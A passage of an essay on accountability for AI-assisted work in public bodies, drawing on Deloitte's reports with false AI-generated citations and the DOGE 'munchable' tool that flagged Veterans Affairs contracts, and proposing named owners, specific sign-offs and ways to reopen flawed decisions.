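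Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show how it found out. In August, a journalist sent the department a welfare academic's list of false references. Deloitte's staff apologised and described the errors as poorly transcribed citations. In September, the firm told the Department of Finance that generative AI had probably contributed to them. The employment department complained that nobody had told it about AI's likely role.

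The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used it to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case "for formatting purposes". But summarising a case is more than formatting, because it involves selecting and rewording material, and this summary contained errors. The case was *Amato*, which had helped end Robodebt, an automated welfare system. Deloitte was reviewing another such system.

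Deloitte acknowledged that its staff had not followed its policy on telling clients about AI. In a letter of 14 October, Deloitte (2025) also accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm had rules for both disclosure and review, but the client could not have told from the finished report that staff had broken them.

The department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte repaid it. The refund was roughly 22% of the contract's original value of about A$440,000.

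Deloitte maintains that the errors did not affect its findings. That may be true of findings based on the computer code, but readers of the original report could not tell which recommendations depended on a source that didn't exist. The correction was not entirely open either. In its letter about the new version, Deloitte says it added a note on the AI use that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had agreed to, but it lists no note on the AI use that probably contributed to the errors. On its web page, the department describes "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", which leaves out the revised case summary.

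A second Australian report suggests that disclosure alone would not have been enough. Western Australia paid Deloitte A$166,000 to study the merger of three universities. This time the report stated that the firm had used generative AI to help gather research, summarise and proofread, but it still cited sources that did not exist. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two costs in an appendix add up to A$659 million, but Deloitte's report gave the total as A$399 million. It isn't clear whether AI caused that mistake, but checking the addition would have caught it. Critics on Reddit first flagged the false references. The state asked for a refund in October 2026, and Cedar News' *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (2026) reports that the state suspended Deloitte from government work in November.

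Clients are starting to change their contracts. After false citations appeared in two reports, Newfoundland and Labrador began asking bidders to declare any planned use of AI, and it can now audit that use (CFJC Today, *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI*, 2026). A watchdog there says it can't investigate Deloitte over one of those reports, which cost C$1.6 million (Brake, *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*, 2026). A client that may want to investigate should write that power into the contract before the work begins. The law firm Mallesons describes Australian model clauses that require a supplier to get written approval before using an AI system, and warns agencies against copying them without considering how they will work in practice.

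### The judgement inside "munchable"

In February 2025, President Trump gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), had no experience in healthcare or government. On his second day, he wrote a tool that used OpenAI models to label contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) "munchable", meaning suitable for cancellation. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, according to ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom.

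ProPublica obtained the code and prompts and asked experts to read them. The prompts told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but left much of the interpretation to the model. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. ProPublica reports that for one contract, the model filled in every field as "not found" but still labeled it "munchable", on the assumption that the services were administrative. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely.

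The label therefore contained several judgements, including that the support services a hospital needs are not patient care, and that missing information counts against a contract, much as the county's agent counted missing postcodes against a clinic. ProPublica found that the only clarifications based on past errors concerned contracts the tool had failed to flag, so the revisions pushed it towards more cancellations. Nobody could have learned any of this from the list of flagged contracts. Lavingia had also published the code himself, and some contractors wrote to ask him why they had lost their work.

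The code doesn't show who decided to cancel contracts. Lavingia gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top. He said people reviewed every contract before termination, and that he would never recommend running his code and following its output. The VA said its staff reviewed each decision several times, but employees told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions.

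At least two dozen contracts on the list had been cancelled by the time ProPublica published its investigation in June 2025. The tool may not have been the reason, since reviewers might have cancelled them anyway. ProPublica reported that Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee later identified 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than the VA had disclosed. Two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate. Outsiders could read the tool's full instructions but had no comparable record of the human reviews that were supposed to correct it.

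### Four owners for the clinic analysis

The county can avoid the three unhelpful answers by naming an owner for each part of the work before the agent opens the data.

| Part | Owner | Answers for | Must be able to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Director of health services | Taking "need" to mean visits | Change the measure |
| Data | Manager of the records system | Known gaps, such as missing postcodes | Attach a warning or withhold the data |
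| Analysis | The analyst | Every step, including the agent's | Delay the report |
| Decision | The board, through its chair | Closing a clinic on this evidence | Postpone the vote |

The last column guards against a crumple zone, where someone takes the blame for a result they had little control over. If the analyst can't delay the report, whoever set the deadline should own the analysis instead. One person can own two parts in a small office, but nobody should review an analysis they own.

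If the fault is discovered after the vote, the analyst has to explain the filter and can't reply that the agent chose it. If the gap was known, the records manager has to explain why nobody warned the analyst about the postcodes. The chair can truthfully say that the board relied on its staff, but must still explain why it closed a clinic based on one measure.

The vendor isn't one of the owners, because it didn't choose the question, the data or the use. Its contract should require it to provide logs, give notice when it changes the model and help investigate errors. Someone should also read the vendor's terms before the county buys the product, so that the county doesn't discover after the closure that they exclude decisions about healthcare. If they do, the county can negotiate, choose another product or knowingly accept the whole responsibility.

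### What a sign-off should state

A signature under "reviewed and approved" shows only that somebody signed. A useful sign-off states what the reviewer checked, what they found and what they left unchecked. For example:

> I compared each clinic's visit records before and after cleaning. The agent had removed 60% of clinic 17's records because they had no postcode. I asked the analyst to restore them, and the clinic is no longer in the bottom three. I did not read the code or compare the complaints summary with the letters. I spent 50 minutes on this review.

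The board learns from this that nobody has checked the complaints summary, so it can ask for that check before it votes. The reviewer also answers only for the stated checks, which is fairer than answering for an entire analysis after a 50-minute review.

Specific statements are also harder to sign without doing the checks they describe. A Deloitte reviewer who had to write "I opened every source in the reference list" would have had to either look for books that did not exist or sign a statement that a journalist could quickly disprove.

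### When the use of a tool drifts

A tool can start as decision support and end up determining the decision without anyone changing its label. This can happen when staff get used to it, managers shorten the time allowed for each case, or another department borrows it for a new purpose. The county should set triggers that require the decision's owner to reconsider the label.

For frequent decisions, one trigger can use the acceptance rate. If staff accept a share A of a tool's outputs and a share e of the outputs are wrong, then

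share of outputs both wrong and accepted ≥ A + e − 1

Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time in tests and staff accept 99% of its outputs. Because they reject only 1%, they catch at most one error in ten. The tool's outputs in effect determine the decisions, even though a person approves each one. A high acceptance rate alone is much weaker evidence of this, because staff should accept nearly everything from a tool that is nearly always right. The calculation requires an error rate measured on the office's own cases.

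The board won't close clinics often enough to calculate a rate, so its triggers should be events. These would include a new use (such as setting next year's clinic budgets from the same ranking), a change of model, and board papers that include the table but leave out the analyst's note. Any staff member should be able to report a trigger. If the owner doesn't respond within, say, ten working days, the stricter label should apply automatically, because otherwise a busy office will leave the old label in place. Reclassification would require the full review and may also change the tool's legal classification.

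### Telling people and reopening decisions

The VA had not disclosed AI's role in choosing contracts, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The county should tell patients about the agent's role before the closure takes effect. The more specific of the two letters about clinic 17 already describes what the agent counted. The letter should also give each owner's job title and contact details, so that a patient who thinks the count is wrong can write to someone who has to reply.

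Robodebt shows why correcting individual cases isn't enough. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal struck down the use of averaging in many decisions, yet the scheme continued until 2019. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept using the same method against other people.

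A process for reopening decisions should therefore cover every analysis that used the faulty step, not just the one someone complained about. Suppose a receptionist reports two weeks after the vote that the count was wrong. The chair pauses the closure, somebody other than the analyst reruns the ranking, and the board votes again. The county also searches its saved queries for the same postcode filter and sends any other affected analysis back to the owner of the decision it informed. The filter might have dropped the same patients from the analysis behind a vaccination plan or a bus timetable. Without saved queries, the county would have to rely on staff to remember where else the filter was used.

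The board should record the date after which it can no longer undo the closure, such as the day the lease ends, and allow time for challenges before then. If an error emerges later, the county can apologise, explain and perhaps pay for transport to another clinic, but patients will have lost a clinic that a correction in the second week would have saved.

### Empty signatures and frightened staff

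The most obvious objection is that sign-off becomes a formality. Deloitte had review processes, and the VA described multiple reviews. A busy reviewer can paste last month's sign-off, including its specific statements, into this month's report. Automation bias makes this more likely.

An office can use its own records to detect some sign-offs given without proper checking. If about 5% of summaries usually contain an error and a reviewer passes 100 in a row without reporting one, either the tool has improved or the reviewer is missing errors. Planting a few known errors would help show which. The office can also repeat a sample of the checks a reviewer reports doing. These measures work for frequent tasks but reveal little about someone who signs off two large analyses a year. For those analyses, the county depends on a second reviewer and on patients who can see the figures. Nobody seems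 to have tested whether detailed sign-offs reduce errors in AI-assisted analysis, so an office should adopt them as a precaution and measure the results.

But personal liability could deter people from using good tools. An analyst who could lose their job over an agent's mistake may go back to counting by hand, which is slower and also produces errors. Or they may use the agent on a personal account without disclosing it, which would leave the county with no log.

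The worry is reasonable for junior staff but weaker for large suppliers. Even Deloitte's letter of apology has a standard footer saying that a scheme approved under professional standards legislation limits the firm's liability, and Deloitte kept more than three-quarters of its fee. The state or the supplier can absorb a financial loss that would ruin an analyst, so they should pay any compensation.

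Aviation offers a model for how to treat individual staff who make mistakes. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The county could promise not to discipline anyone for an honest error that they report, while treating a false sign-off or concealed use of AI as misconduct. Under that rule, the analyst who missed the postcode filter would have to explain the mistake to the board in public but would keep their job. Some patients of clinic 17 might think that too lenient, but the next analyst who finds a fault after a vote would have much less reason to hide it.
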